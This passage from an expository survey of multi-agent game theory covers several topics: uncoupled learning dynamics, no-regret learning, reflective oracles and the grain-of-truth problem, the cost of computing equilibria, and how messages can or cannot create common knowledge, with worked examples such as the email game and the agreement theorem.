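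Anyone looking at the table can see the pattern, and Nachbar finds it disturbing that in cases like this the players don't. Each believes the others choose with fixed probabilities, although none of them does. A cleverer agent could exploit the long runs, but if all three became cleverer in the same way, the runs would change. Nachbar's theorem suggests that some such naivety is unavoidable.

### Adaptation without knowing others' payoffs

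Hart and Mas-Colell's *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (2003) rules out a large class of alternatives to fictitious play as ways to bring three agents to equilibrium. A rule is uncoupled if each agent adjusts its behaviour using its own payoffs and everyone's current behaviour, but not the others' payoffs. The theorem covers uncoupled rules that are smooth, deterministic and memoryless, and its proof uses versions of Jordan's game with slightly different payoffs.

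Let *x*, *y* and *z* be the probabilities with which A, B and C show heads, and let *x*\*, *y*\* and *z*\* be their equilibrium values. A is indifferent when B shows heads with probability *y*\*, so A's payoffs determine *y*\*. Similarly, B's payoffs determine *z*\*, and C's determine *x*\*.

Now suppose that B is already at *y*\*. As far as A's payoffs go, the current values of *x* and *z* might be the equilibrium values too, since those depend on payoffs that A's rule doesn't use. A rule that always leads to equilibrium must stay there once it arrives, so A mustn't move when *y* = *y*\*, whatever *x* and *z* are. Close to the equilibrium, A therefore reacts only to B's distance from *y*\*. The same reasoning applies to B and C, which gives, to a first approximation:

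- rate of change of *x* = *α* × (*y* − *y*\*)
- rate of change of *y* = *β* × (*z* − *z*\*)
- rate of change of *z* = *γ* × (*x* − *x*\*)

Small departures from equilibrium then grow or shrink like *e*^(*λt*), where *λ*³ = *αβγ*. Unless *αβγ* is zero, this equation has three solutions, at least one with a positive real part, so some departures grow. If *αβγ* is zero, nothing in these equations pulls the agents back to equilibrium. In Jordan's game, where A and B want to match and C doesn't, *α* and *β* would naturally be positive and *γ* negative, and the agents spiral outwards. With two agents the equation would be *λ*² = *αβ*, and in matching pennies they would circle the equilibrium without moving towards or away from it, at least to a first approximation.

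The theorem doesn't cover hypothesis testing, which uses randomness and memory. It also doesn't apply to agents that know one another's payoffs, since A could then work out *x*\* and go there.

### Learning without regret

Uncoupled agents can do better if they aim for correlated equilibrium. An agent has no regret if, over a long record, it couldn't have gained by replacing one of its actions with another throughout. For example, A regrets U if, in the rounds where it chose U, D would have earned more on average against what B and C actually did. In *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* (2000), Hart and Mas-Colell describe a rule under which an agent switches actions with a probability proportional to this regret. The rule is uncoupled, and the agent doesn't need a model of the others.

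If all the agents use it, the long-run frequencies of their combined actions approach the set of correlated equilibria. The reason is almost a matter of definition. Let *η*(U, *b*, *c*) be the proportion of rounds in which A chose U, B chose *b* and C chose *c*. The condition that A doesn't regret choosing U instead of D is then the same inequality that defines a correlated equilibrium, with frequencies in place of prior probabilities. (Some no-regret rules only guarantee that an agent couldn't have done better by choosing one fixed action in every round. They lead to a larger set, the coarse correlated equilibria.)

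The frequencies approach a set, and they may keep moving within it. In Jordan's game, the set includes more than the Nash equilibrium. For example, it includes the case where the six different combinations in the table of rounds each occur one sixth of the time. When A shows heads, B also shows heads two times out of three, so A has no reason to regret heads, and the same check works for every action of every agent. Each agent wins in four of the six combinations, or two thirds of the time, compared with half the time in the Nash equilibrium.

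Agents that learned these frequencies would still not share a prediction about each other. Suppose A shows heads and C shows tails. B showed heads in exactly 2/3 of the past rounds in which A showed heads, so A gives B a 2/3 probability of showing heads. B showed heads in exactly 1/3 of the rounds in which C showed tails, so C gives B a 1/3 probability.

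## Can a program contain a correct model of programs that model it?

Learning from play works only if an agent's prior already covers the others' policies, and no prior covers every policy. A program that has another program's source code can predict it without learning, by running it, but this fails when the programs all run each other in a loop. Suppose robot A's program starts by running a copy of B's, B's starts by running a copy of C's, and C's starts by running a copy of A's. Each copy starts another copy, so no robot ever chooses an action.

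### The diagonal argument

No program can correctly predict every program that can run it. Let P be any program that reads an opponent's source code and always finishes with a prediction of heads or tails. We can write an opponent D that runs P on D's own code and then shows the side that P didn't predict. D finishes because P does, and P is wrong about D. A faster computer or a cleverer method doesn't help, because we can write such a D for any P.

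*Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* proves a similar result for sequences. For every computable predictor, there is a computable sequence that it cannot predict at all. Each such sequence has a predictor that gets it right, but no single computable predictor works for all of them. *The IMP game* (2016) traces this contest between a predictor and an avoider to work by Scriven, and treats it as repeated matching pennies.

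The same contradiction can arise when all the agents are trying to win. In Jordan's three-player matching pennies, each agent has to predict only one other. If all three correctly predicted a definite action, A would choose the same side as B, and B the same side as C, but C would choose the opposite side from A. Any two of the agents could be right, but not all three.

Giving programs a halting oracle doesn't help either. This is an imaginary device that can determine whether any ordinary program will ever finish. A program with a halting oracle can predict ordinary programs, but in general it can't predict others that have one too.

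### Reflective oracles

The predictor P could give a probability instead of a definite answer. D would then show whichever side P gives the lower probability. If P gives both sides a probability of exactly 1/2, the prediction is right only if D actually randomises. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) defines a hypothetical device that makes D randomise in this case.

Programs send the oracle questions of the form "Is the probability that program M returns 1 greater than *p*?", where M may itself send questions to the same oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above *p* and no if it is below *p*. If the probability is exactly *p*, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds.

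Suppose M queries the oracle about whether M returns 1 with probability above 1/2, then returns 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Let *q* be the probability that the oracle answers yes, so that M returns 1 with probability 1 − *q*. If *q* were below 1/2, M would return 1 with probability above 1/2, so the oracle would have to answer yes every time, making *q* equal to 1. If *q* were above 1/2, the oracle would have to answer no every time, making *q* equal to 0. Both cases are contradictory, so *q* must be 1/2.

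The proof that such an oracle exists generalises this case. Suppose a graph has *q* on the horizontal axis and the answers the rule permits for each *q* on the vertical axis. The graph stays at 1 until *q* reaches 1/2, drops vertically to 0, and stays there. A consistent oracle is a point where this graph crosses the diagonal, and the only crossing is on the vertical drop. If the oracle couldn't randomise, the drop would be a gap, and the diagonal would pass through it. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees a crossing in any finite number of dimensions, as long as the graph has no gaps of this kind and the permitted answers always form an unbroken (convex) set. Fallenstein and colleagues use an infinite-dimensional version because there are infinitely many questions. The proof doesn't show how to find the oracle.

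Agents can use the oracle to choose actions. Suppose an agent's payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and let *h* and *t* be its expected payoffs from heads and tails. A helper program returns 1 with probability (*h* − *t* + 1)/2, which is above 1/2 exactly when heads is better. The agent queries the oracle about whether this probability is above 1/2 and shows heads if the answer is yes. The helper calls the other agents' programs, but each of those only queries the oracle once, so they all halt.

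In matching pennies, let *x* and *y* be the probabilities that A and B show heads. A wins if the coins match, so heads is worth *y* to A and tails is worth 1 − *y*. A's helper returns 1 with probability (*y* − (1 − *y*) + 1)/2, which equals *y*. A is therefore asking whether B will probably show heads. B wins if the coins differ, so its helper returns 1 with probability 1 − *x*.

If *y* were above 1/2, A would always show heads, so B would always show tails and *y* would be 0. If *y* were below 1/2, A would always show tails, so B would always show heads and *y* would be 1. Both cases are contradictory, so *y* must be 1/2. B mixes only if the answer to its own question is a tie, so *x* must be 1/2 as well.

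The three-player version works the same way. The helpers return 1 with probabilities *y*, *z* and 1 − *x*, where *z* is C's probability of heads. If *y* were above 1/2, A would always show heads, so C would always show tails, and so would B, making *y* equal to 0. Again, all three probabilities have to be 1/2. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that, for any number of agents, the agents' probabilities form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle follows its rule on the agents' questions.

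### What sharing an oracle assumes

A and B both ask the same oracle about C, so they can't disagree about C's probabilities. Theorem B needs a common prior and common knowledge of joint predictions to establish this agreement. The oracle also answers each call independently, even when two calls contain the same question, so the actions of agents with no other shared signal can't be correlated. Each agent's helper contains a correct description of the others' programs and of its own payoffs.

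The oracle also selects the equilibrium. In the handover game, the rule allows an oracle that sends both robots to the north dock, another that sends both to the south dock, and a third that sends each north with probability 1/3. Fallenstein and colleagues show that every Nash equilibrium of a game has an oracle that produces it.

If A used the first oracle and B the second, the robots would miss each other, even though each would find its own oracle's answers consistent. If there were a third agent, C, A and B might also get conflicting answers about it. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) describe the oracle as selecting "a commonly-known fixed point" in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. They admit that the critical assumption that all the players use the same oracle is hard to justify. They suggest, more speculatively, that it might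 be reasonable for members of a common culture or for parts of a single mind. The oracle therefore shows that correct mutual models are logically possible, but it doesn't explain how separately built agents would come to share them.

### Learning with an oracle

Agents that don't know one another's programs need a prior with a grain of truth, as in Kalai and Lehrer's theorem. It is hard to find a large set of policies that also contains the best responses to priors over that set.

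It is easy to find small sets of policies that contain a best response to any prior over the set. One example, in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, is the set of all policies that cooperate until some fixed round, or until the other player defects, and defect from then on. If tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last action, is added, the set no longer contains a best response to every prior.

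*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) uses the set of everything a program can do with random bits and a reflective oracle. This includes every policy an ordinary program can carry out. A program with the oracle can compute the predictions of a prior over the whole set and choose a best response by using the oracle to compare the values of actions, so an agent that reasons about the whole set is still a member of it.

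This set also contains Nachbar's evil twin, but here the twin can't reliably predict what the agent will do. When the agent's two actions are tied, the oracle chooses between them at random, and a twin that asks the same question gets its own independent answer. Wyeth and colleagues point out that Nachbar's impossibility result needs a condition that this set violates. For every randomising policy in the set, the set must also contain a deterministic policy that always takes an action to which the randomising policy gives a reasonable probability.

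Foster and Young's result doesn't apply either, because it adds random real numbers to the payoffs, and a program could compute almost none of the resulting payoffs. With computable payoffs, the oracle can influence the exact values in an agent's prior enough to make two actions tie.

The table shows what the two papers on learning prove, along with the original result on oracles. An ε-best response is a policy whose payoff is within a small amount ε of the best possible payoff.

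| Agents | What they know | Games | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallenstein and colleagues' agents | The others' programs and the game | Single-round games with finitely many actions | They play a Nash equilibrium |
| Leike and colleagues' informed agents | The others' policies and the game | Any computable game, however long | They play a Nash equilibrium, including off-path |
| Wyeth and colleagues' Bayesian agents | The game and all past actions | Infinitely repeated games with computable payoffs | Play eventually comes close to an approximate Nash equilibrium |
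| Thompson sampling agents (both papers on learning) | Only their own actions and observations | Any computable game | The probability that each plays an ε-best response approaches 1 |

All four results hold for any number of agents. The 2016 paper said that Bayesian agents must also know that the others are Bayesian, but Wyeth and colleagues found that they don't need to.

Bayesian agents can fail if they don't know the game. In one example by Leike and colleagues, A repeats heads, heads, tails forever, while B always shows heads. A wins two thirds of the rounds and B wins one third. B could easily do better, but it starts out believing that if it ever departs from its usual policy, it will probably get nothing from then on. A believes the same about its own policy. Both priors have a grain of truth, but neither agent ever tests its belief, as in a self-confirming equilibrium.

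Thompson sampling solves this by adding exploration. The agent picks one hypothesis about its environment at random, according to its current probabilities, and acts for a while as if it were true. Then it updates the probabilities and picks again. These agents needn't know at first that any other agents exist. Their hypotheses can cover collusion between others, so C needn't assume that A and B act independently. However, their predictions about situations that never arise can stay wrong.

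### How far this is from a program

No program can compute a reflective oracle, but Leike and colleagues prove that at least one is limit-computable. A program can produce guesses at each of its answers that converge to the right one, but the program can't determine how close its current guess is.

The program searches through partial oracles, which answer only the first *k* questions, to a precision of 2^−*k*. It runs the programs in those questions for *k* steps and checks whether the answers follow the rule. It then tries to extend the partial oracle to *k* + 1 questions, and backtracks if no extension works. For *k* = 10 there are 1,025^10, or about 10^30, partial oracles, although the search doesn't have to visit them all. Agents that searched in different orders might end up with different oracles, so they would have to agree on the details of the search beforehand.

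Leike and colleagues call their solution purely theoretical. The convergence theorems also don't specify how many rounds the learning takes.

### A paradox about beliefs

In 2006, Adam Brandenburger and Jerome Keisler published a related contradiction that doesn't involve programs or probabilities. It arises from supposing that Ann believes that Bob assumes that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong. Bob's "assumption" is his strongest belief about Ann, which implies all his other beliefs about her.

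*A Non-Self-Referential Paradox in Epistemic Game Theory* (2016) describes a contradiction that arises when Ann believes that Bob assumes that she believes his assumption is wrong. If she does believe it is wrong, then what she thinks Bob assumes is true. She knows her own beliefs, so she must believe that his assumption is right. If she doesn't believe it is wrong, then what she thinks Bob assumes is false, so she must believe that his assumption is wrong.

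Brandenburger and Keisler concluded that no model of two agents' beliefs can be complete for a language that can describe the model itself in ordinary (first-order) logic. There is always some statement about one agent that the other can't assume. The belief systems in Aumann and Brandenburger's theorems avoid this problem because they only need to include some of the possible types.

One way to avoid the paradox is to restrict the language. Brandenburger and Keisler constructed a complete model for statements that don't use "not". Abramsky and Zvesper (2010), in *From Lawvere to Brandenburger-Keisler*, explain why this works. The paradox needs a statement equivalent to its own negation, which can't exist, but the operations available without "not" can leave some statements unchanged. Reflective oracles keep "not" and avoid the contradiction by answering at random.

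Abramsky and Zvesper also extend the argument to longer chains, such as A believing that B believes that C assumes something. They show that the extended argument reduces to a familiar diagonal argument about a single agent, so the third agent doesn't cause the paradox. *The Sources of Unknowability and Self-refutation in Epistemic and Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2026) likewise traces the multi-agent version to the kind of reasoning behind Russell's paradox.

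### Irrational probabilities

Fallenstein and colleagues show that any method for finding Nash equilibria can also produce part of a reflective oracle. They take a set of *n* questions about programs, where each program asks the oracle at most *B* questions, all from the same set. They then construct a game with *n*(2*B* + 1) players whose equilibria give the oracle's answers. For example, three questions with up to four calls each require a game with 27 players. The difficulty of finding equilibria therefore matters, and it changes when a third agent is added.

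A game with two agents and rational payoffs (whole numbers or fractions) always has an equilibrium in which every probability is rational, but a game with three agents may not. John Nash pointed out the three-agent case in 1951, according to *Computational Complexity of the Hylland-Zeckhauser Scheme for One-Sided Matching Markets* (2020). The following game is a simple example.

| Agent | Payoff from heads | Payoff from tails |
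|---|---|---|
| A | 2 if B shows heads, otherwise 0 | 1 if C shows heads, otherwise 0 |
| B | 1 if C shows heads, otherwise 0 | 1 if A shows heads, otherwise 0 |
| C | 1 | 4 if A and B both show heads, otherwise 0 |

In equilibrium, C must be indifferent between heads and tails. If tails were better, C would always show tails, so A would always show heads, B would always show tails, and showing tails would be worth nothing to C. If heads were better, C would always show heads. A would then always show heads too, since otherwise B would always show heads and A would want to match it. But A always shows heads only if B shows heads at least half the time, and then tails is worth at least 2 to C.

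Similar reasoning shows that A and B must be indifferent as well. With *x*, *y* and *z* as their probabilities of heads, this gives three equations:

- A is indifferent if 2*y* = *z*.
- B is indifferent if *z* = *x*.
- C is indifferent if 4*xy* = 1.

Therefore 2*x*² = 1, so *x* is 1/√2, or about 0.707. The other two probabilities are *y* ≈ 0.354 and *z* ≈ 0.707. None of the three is a ratio of whole numbers. The square appears because C's payoff depends on what A and B do together. With two agents, each condition involves only one other agent's probabilities, so it never multiplies two agents' probabilities together.

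If the agents round *x* to 0.707 and *y* to 0.3535, tails is worth 0.9997 to C and heads is worth 1. C's best response is then to always show heads, but it loses almost nothing by mixing. For real programs, the useful question is therefore how hard it is to find an approximate equilibrium.

### The cost of finding an equilibrium

*Equilibria, Fixed Points, and Complexity Classes* (2008) notes that an algorithm directly proves that an equilibrium exists for two agents, but the only known proofs for three or more use a fixed-point theorem. Finding an equilibrium for three agents is complete for the problem class FIXP, meaning it is as hard as any problem in the class. These problems amount to finding a fixed point of a function built from operations such as addition, multiplication and taking a maximum.

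*The complexity of computing a (quasi-)perfect equilibrium* (2014) explains that if the function consists only of straight-line pieces, the class becomes PPAD, which contains the two-player problem. Nobody knows an efficient general method for either class.

For three agents, it also matters whether an "approximate" equilibrium means strategies from which no agent can gain much by switching, or probabilities close to those of an exact equilibrium. Finding the second kind is as hard as approximating a solution to any other problem in FIXP.

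A designer may also want an equilibrium with some extra property, such as that no other outcome would make one agent better off without making another worse off. *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024) reports that many questions about whether such equilibria exist are NP-complete for two agents. With three agents, many of these questions are as hard as deciding whether a given system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. In most cases this remains true even if every payoff is 0 or 1.

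Agents that each know only their own payoffs also have to communicate. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) describes a result by Babichenko and Rubinstein for two agents with *N* actions each. In the worst case, finding even an approximate Nash equilibrium takes a number of bits that grows at least as fast as some fixed power of *N*. Göös and Rubinstein later raised this lower bound to almost *N*², which is close to the number of bits needed to send a whole payoff table. So no uncoupled learning rule can reach an approximate Nash equilibrium quickly in every large game, even with only two agents.

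Hart and Mansour studied games in which many agents each have two actions. According to *On the Communication Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibria* (2013), their bound for mixed equilibria relies on a game whose equilibrium probabilities need exponentially many digits to write down. For example, squaring 1/2 ten times gives a probability that takes 1,024 binary digits. Such a small probability can usually be rounded to zero in an approximate equilibrium, so their method doesn't obviously carry over to that case.

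A correlated equilibrium takes much less computation to find. Its conditions are linear in the probabilities of combined actions, however many agents there are, so a solution with rational probabilities always exists when the payoffs are rational. Linear programming can find one efficiently from the payoff table. In the game with irrational probabilities, a mediator needs only two coin tosses. The first decides whether to recommend heads to A and tails to C or the reverse, and the second decides what to recommend to B. None of the three can gain by disobeying.

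If each agent has two actions, the payoff table doubles in length with each added agent, and for twenty agents it has over a million rows. Agents that use no-regret learning don't have to send the table, because each announces only its action in each round. Under some no-regret rules, an agent's average regret after *T* rounds is of the order of 1/√*T*, however many other agents there are. Reducing it to about 0.01 takes on the order of 10,000 rounds, in which the twenty agents together send about 200,000 bits.

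## Can messages create common knowledge among three or more agents?

Theorem B requires joint predictions to be common knowledge. Agents could send one another their predictive models, but exchanging messages almost never creates common knowledge.

### Confirmations over an unreliable channel

Jim Gray formalised this difficulty in 1978 as the coordinated attack problem. According to *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (2026), it was the first problem in distributed computing to be proved unsolvable. Two generals camp on separate hills and will win only if they attack together. They communicate by messenger, and the enemy may capture him. General A proposes an attack at dawn but won't attack unless he knows that B received the message, so B sends a confirmation. B won't attack unless he knows that the confirmation arrived, so A must confirm that too, and so on.

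Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, explain why no number of confirmations is enough, even if every messenger happens to get through. Suppose a plan guaranteed that the generals always attack together or not at all, and that they attacked after ten delivered messages. The sender of the tenth message attacks without knowing whether it arrived, so the receiver must attack even if the message is lost. Nine messages would therefore have been enough. By the same argument, eight would have been, and so on down to none, but without any messages B wouldn't know about the attack.

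Under such a plan, neither general could take part in the attack without knowing that both were attacking. The attack would therefore be a public event and so common knowledge, whereas each delivered message adds at most one level of "knows that". Halpern and Moses prove that, for groups of any size, if messages can always fail to arrive, the only facts that become common knowledge are those that would have become so had no message arrived. For example, robots with a shared clock can have common knowledge that it is five o'clock without exchanging messages.

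### Uncertain delivery times

Even a reliable channel may not create common knowledge. Suppose it is common knowledge that every message from A to B arrives either immediately or after exactly one second. At noon, A sends B its predictive model of C in a message without a timestamp.

A can't be sure that B has the model until one second past noon. B doesn't know when A sent it. If it arrived immediately, A will need another second to be sure, so B waits one second after receiving the model before concluding that A is sure. Since B may have received it at one second past noon, A can't be sure that B has drawn this conclusion until two seconds past noon. Each further round of this reasoning takes another second, so the robots never reach common knowledge.

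Uncertainty about the delay prevents the model from becoming common knowledge. If every message took exactly one second, the model would be common knowledge at one second past noon. The same would be true if the robots shared a clock and A included the sending time.

Real clocks and channels are never perfectly precise. Halpern and Moses prove that with any such imprecision, a fact can't become common knowledge unless it was common knowledge from the start. This also applies to people, who don't all take in a spoken announcement at the same instant. So, strictly speaking, the cook's announcement to the three messy diners didn't create common knowledge. The diners can still safely reason as if it had, because nothing they see later will contradict the assumption that they all understood him at the same instant.

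Gonczarowski and Moses (2023) propose a new definition of common knowledge that doesn't require everyone to acquire the knowledge simultaneously. It matches the usual definition when nothing changes over time.

Halpern and Moses describe three weaker states that agents can reach in practice.

| State | When the agents know the fact | A channel that can produce it | What the agents can coordinate |
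|---|---|---|---|
| ε-common knowledge | Within ε seconds of one another | A broadcast that reaches everyone, with arrival times at most ε apart | Actions at most ε seconds apart |
| Timestamped common knowledge | At time T on their own clocks | A message certain to arrive before any clock shows T | Actions at T on each agent's clock |
| Eventual common knowledge | At some time, with no limit | A broadcast that eventually reaches everyone | Actions that everyone eventually takes |

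In each case, the agents also know, within the same limits, that they are in this state. All three states depend on reliable delivery. If messengers can get lost, the generals can't even guarantee that if one attacks, the other will eventually follow, though they can make this very likely if they know how often that happens.

### The email game

Ariel Rubinstein used the email game in 1989 to show that more confirmations don't necessarily make coordination more likely. Liang (2022) works through the game in detail in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*.

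Suppose robots A and B can each wait or lift. On 60 per cent of days there is no crate, and each gets 1 if both wait. On the other days there is a crate, and each gets 1 if both lift it. A robot that lifts alone loses 2, and every other outcome is worth 0. Only A can see whether there is a crate. If there is, A's computer automatically sends B a message, B's computer confirms it, A's confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message gets lost. Each message gets lost with probability *e*, and each robot sees only how many messages its own computer has sent.

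Suppose A waits when there is no crate. If B hears nothing, either there is no crate or the first message got lost. When *e* is 0.01, these have prior probabilities of 0.6 and 0.004, so B is more than 99 per cent sure that there is no crate, and waits.

Now suppose A's computer has sent one message and received no reply. Either the message got lost, which has probability *e*, or it arrived and the reply got lost, which has probability (1 − *e*)*e*. A therefore gives the first explanation a probability of

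*e* / (*e* + (1 − *e*)*e*) = 1/(2 − *e*).

The probability that the first explanation is right is always above one half, and is about 0.503 when *e* is 0.01. In that case, B has heard nothing and waits. Lifting is therefore worth at most 0.497 × 1 − 0.503 × 2, or about −0.51, to A, while waiting is worth at least 0. So A waits, even though it can see the crate.

B is in a similar position if its computer has sent one confirmation and received nothing more. The confirmation probably got lost, in which case A has sent only one message and is waiting, so B waits too. The same reasoning applies to A after two messages, B after two, and so on. When *e* is 0.01, the robots never lift the crate, even though an average of 99 messages arrive before one gets lost.

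This depends on the penalty for lifting alone. If it were 0.5 instead of 2, A could lift whenever there was a crate, and B whenever it had received a message. After one unanswered message, A would still expect a payoff of about 0.25 from lifting.

Switching off the confirmations also helps. A would then send one message and be 99 per cent sure that B had received it. If B lifts whenever it receives a message, A's expected payoff from lifting is 0.99 − 0.02 = 0.97. With confirmations, there is always a last message, and its sender, getting no reply, suspects that it was lost.

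A third agent can help too, as one of Liang's exercises shows. Suppose A and B each report to a hub, C, when they are ready to lift. Once C has heard from both, it sends each of them a message. They confirm it, and C sends the next message only when it has both confirmations. If A stops hearing from C, there are four possible explanations, which are about equally likely when *e* is small:

- C's last message to B got lost.
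- A's confirmation got lost.
- B's confirmation got lost.
- C's next message to A got lost.

B has received fewer messages than A only in the first case, so the probability that B is behind has fallen from about one half to about one quarter. A and B can now coordinate as long as the loss from lifting alone is less than about three times the gain from lifting together. For example, with a loss of 2 and a gain of 1, both can lift as soon as they hear from C.

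### Exchanging predictions

Agents can repeatedly announce their current predictions instead of confirming that a message arrived. By the agreement theorem, agents with a common prior must agree once their predictions are common knowledge. *We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) shows that two such agents eventually reach the same probability if each has finitely many possible pieces of information and they keep announcing their probabilities and updating on what they hear.

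Liang gives an example with nine equally likely situations. Suppose C turns left in situations 3 and 4 and right in the others. A knows only which of the groups 1–3, 4–6 and 7–9 contains the actual situation. B knows only whether it is in 1–4, in 5–8 or is 9. The actual situation is 1.

| Round | A's probability for left | B's probability for left | What the announcements reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
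| 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 | Nothing that A or B didn't know |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | A's group is 1–3 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | Nothing further |

In the first round, A's announcement of 1/3 implies that A's group is 1–3 or 4–6, which B already knew. B's announcement of 1/2 implies that B's group is 1–4, which A already knew. But if A's group had been 4–6, A would have inferred from B's announcement that the situation was 4 and switched to a probability of 1. When A repeats 1/3, B can rule out 4–6.

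A and B could seem deadlocked to someone listening to the first two rounds. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis prove that agents can seem deadlocked for any number of rounds before they suddenly agree.

The probability they agree on may also not reflect much of what they know. Suppose A sees one lamp and B sees another, each lamp is equally likely to be red or green, and C turns left if the colours match. Whatever colours they see, A and B both think the probability that C turns left is one half. They agree immediately and learn nothing, although telling each other the colours would have made them certain. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis show that such cases are rare. In this example, if either lamp were even slightly more likely to be green than red, the announced probabilities would reveal the colours.

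The procedure also works for three or more agents if everyone hears every announcement. Each announcement either rules out some situations for at least one agent or changes nothing, so if there are finitely many situations, the agents eventually stop ruling any out. The predictions are then common knowledge, so they are equal.

The agents also have to be honest, and what they are predicting must not change while they talk. If C hears the others' predictions before choosing its action, it may change its plans, and in matching pennies it may have good reason to prove them wrong.

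### Messages in pairs

Agents often exchange messages privately instead of making public announcements. Suppose A, B and C are predicting whether a delivery will arrive, and A reports only to B, B only to C, and C only to A. According to Ménager's *Consensus, communication and knowledge*, Parikh and Krasucki proved in 1990 that agents in such arrangements reach consensus if the rule that turns their information into reports is convex. A rule is convex if an agent that knows only that one of two mutually exclusive cases holds reports a weighted average of what it would report in each case.

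Probabilities satisfy this condition, and they lead to agreement when the agents have a common prior, for a fairly simple reason. Suppose the agents keep reporting until nobody learns anything more, so that B always knows A's prediction. Under the common prior, the delivery arrives in 70 per cent of the situations in which A's prediction is 0.7. B can recognise these situations, so its predictions must average 0.7 across them. The same holds for every other value of A's prediction. B's predictions therefore vary across situations at least as much as A's do, and they vary by the same amount only if the two are always equal. Likewise, C's predictions vary at least as much as B's, and A's at least as much as C's. This is possible only if all three predictions are always equal.

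Parikh and Krasucki found that a weaker condition, union consistency, may not be enough. Union consistency requires only that if an agent would make the same report in either of two mutually exclusive cases, it also makes that report when it knows only that one of them holds.

For example, suppose there are three lamps, each independently red or green, and three robots that can each see two of the lamps. The robots all follow the same rule for what to report.

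| Robot | Lamps it sees | Lamp whose colour it reports | Robot that receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 3 | 1 | B |
| B | 1 and 2 | 2 | C |
| C | 2 and 3 | 3 | A |

The rule can satisfy union consistency. For instance, A would report the colour of lamp 1 whether lamp 3 was red or green, and would do the same if it couldn't see lamp 3. But every robot receives a report on a lamp it can already see, so no robot ever learns anything and the three reports stay different. If the robots made the same reports publicly, each would immediately learn the colour of the lamp it can't see.

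This can't happen with two agents, because their messages can't travel in a ring. Krasucki proved in 1996 that union consistency is enough whenever the communication network contains no cycle. In a line where A and C each talk only with B, B would tell A the colour of lamp 2.

Even if the agents reach consensus, it may not be common knowledge. Suppose A tells B that its prediction is 0.7, B tells C that its own prediction is also 0.7, and C's prediction happens to be 0.7 too. All three agree, but A has heard from nobody. Parikh and Krasucki argued that this can happen. Heifetz (1996), in *Comment on Consensus without Common Knowledge*, made the idea precise by including the stage of the conversation in the description of each situation.

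*Efficient communication, common knowledge, and consensus* shows that private exchanges may fail to make the agents' reports common knowledge even under a "fair" protocol, contrary to earlier claims. The remedy is for each agent to send its own report together with the latest one it knows of from every other agent. In the example, C would tell A both B's prediction and its own.

### Telling everyone separately

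A public announcement can create common knowledge where the same message sent privately to each agent would not. If the cook had whispered to each diner that at least one of them was messy, without the others noticing, the diners would have learned nothing new and nobody would ever have wiped their face. Halpern and Moses make the same point with a father who takes each of his muddy children aside.

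For the same reason, if B and C receive A's predictive model in separate private messages, neither learns that the other has it. They would learn this from a visible list of recipients. If everyone were also certain that every copy arrived at a known time, the model would be common knowledge from then on.

Bach and Tsakas showed that three private exchanges can in principle replace a public announcement, but each exchange must create common knowledge between its two agents. Over an unreliable channel, each pair faces the two generals' problem.

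### Common p-belief

Morris and Shin (1996), in *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination*, note that perfect coordination requires common knowledge. Agents that can accept occasional failures may need only common *p*-belief, which Monderer and Samet introduced in 1989. A fact is common *p*-belief if every agent believes it with probability at least *p*, every agent believes with probability at least *p* that they all do, and so on without end.

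Common *p*-belief, like common knowledge, has an equivalent finite definition. Liang calls an event "evident *p*-belief" if, whenever it occurs, every agent gives it a probability of at least *p*. A fact is common *p*-belief if such an event has occurred and, whenever that event occurs, every agent gives the fact a probability of at least *p*.

Suppose A sends a message to B and C, and each copy has a 1 per cent chance of getting lost. If both copies arrive, B and C are each 99 per cent sure that the other's copy arrived, and A is 98 per cent sure that both did. So it is common 0.98-belief that both copies arrived, without any confirmations. In the email game, by contrast, a chain of confirmations produces many levels of knowledge, but however many arrive, it is never common *p*-belief that there is a crate for any *p* above about 0.4975.

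Monderer and Samet also proved an approximate version of the agreement theorem. If agents with a common prior have common *p*-belief of their predictions, those predictions differ by at most 2(1 − *p*). If *p* is 0.95, the difference is at most 0.1, so two agents couldn't assign probabilities of 0.7 and 0.4 to C turning left.

To see why, let E be the evident event, and suppose C turns left in a proportion *q* of it. A makes the same prediction in every one of its information groups that overlaps with E, so by averaging, that prediction equals the proportion of left turns across all these groups combined. E accounts for at least *p* of their total probability, so A's prediction can't differ from *q* by more than 1 − *p*. The same is true of B, so the two predictions can't differ from each other by more than 2(1 − *p*).

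The argument gives a tighter bound of 1 − *p*, or 0.05 here, on the difference between the two predictions, because both must lie between *pq* and *pq* + 1 − *p*. The argument works for any number of agents predicting the same event.

The *p* needed for action depends on the payoffs. If lifting together is worth 1 and lifting alone is worth −2, a robot should lift if it is at least 2/3 sure that the others will. Common *p*-belief with *p* of at least 2/3 is then enough, because each robot can lift whenever the evident event occurs and expect the others to do the same. If the crate needs every robot, A can coordinate up to forty others with a single message to each, since all forty messages arrive with probability 0.99^40, or about 0.669. With forty-one others, the probability falls to 0.662, and A would do better to wait. Even with forty or fewer, the robots will sometimes fail, because A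 lifts whether or not all the messages arrive.

### Common knowledge of strategies

What an agent learns from a message may also depend on what it knows about the sender's strategy. Sierra Miranda and Studer (2025), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies*, give an example from Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and can give only a few hints. In a simplified version, B holds a 1, C holds a 2, and the players have to play the 1 first. A tells C about the 2. B, who moves next, can infer from this hint that she holds a 1, because she knows A's strategy is to tell her if she doesn't.

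This works only if B knows A's strategy. For A to rely on it, A must also know that B knows it. If A isn't sure of this, giving the hint is risky, even if B would have understood it.

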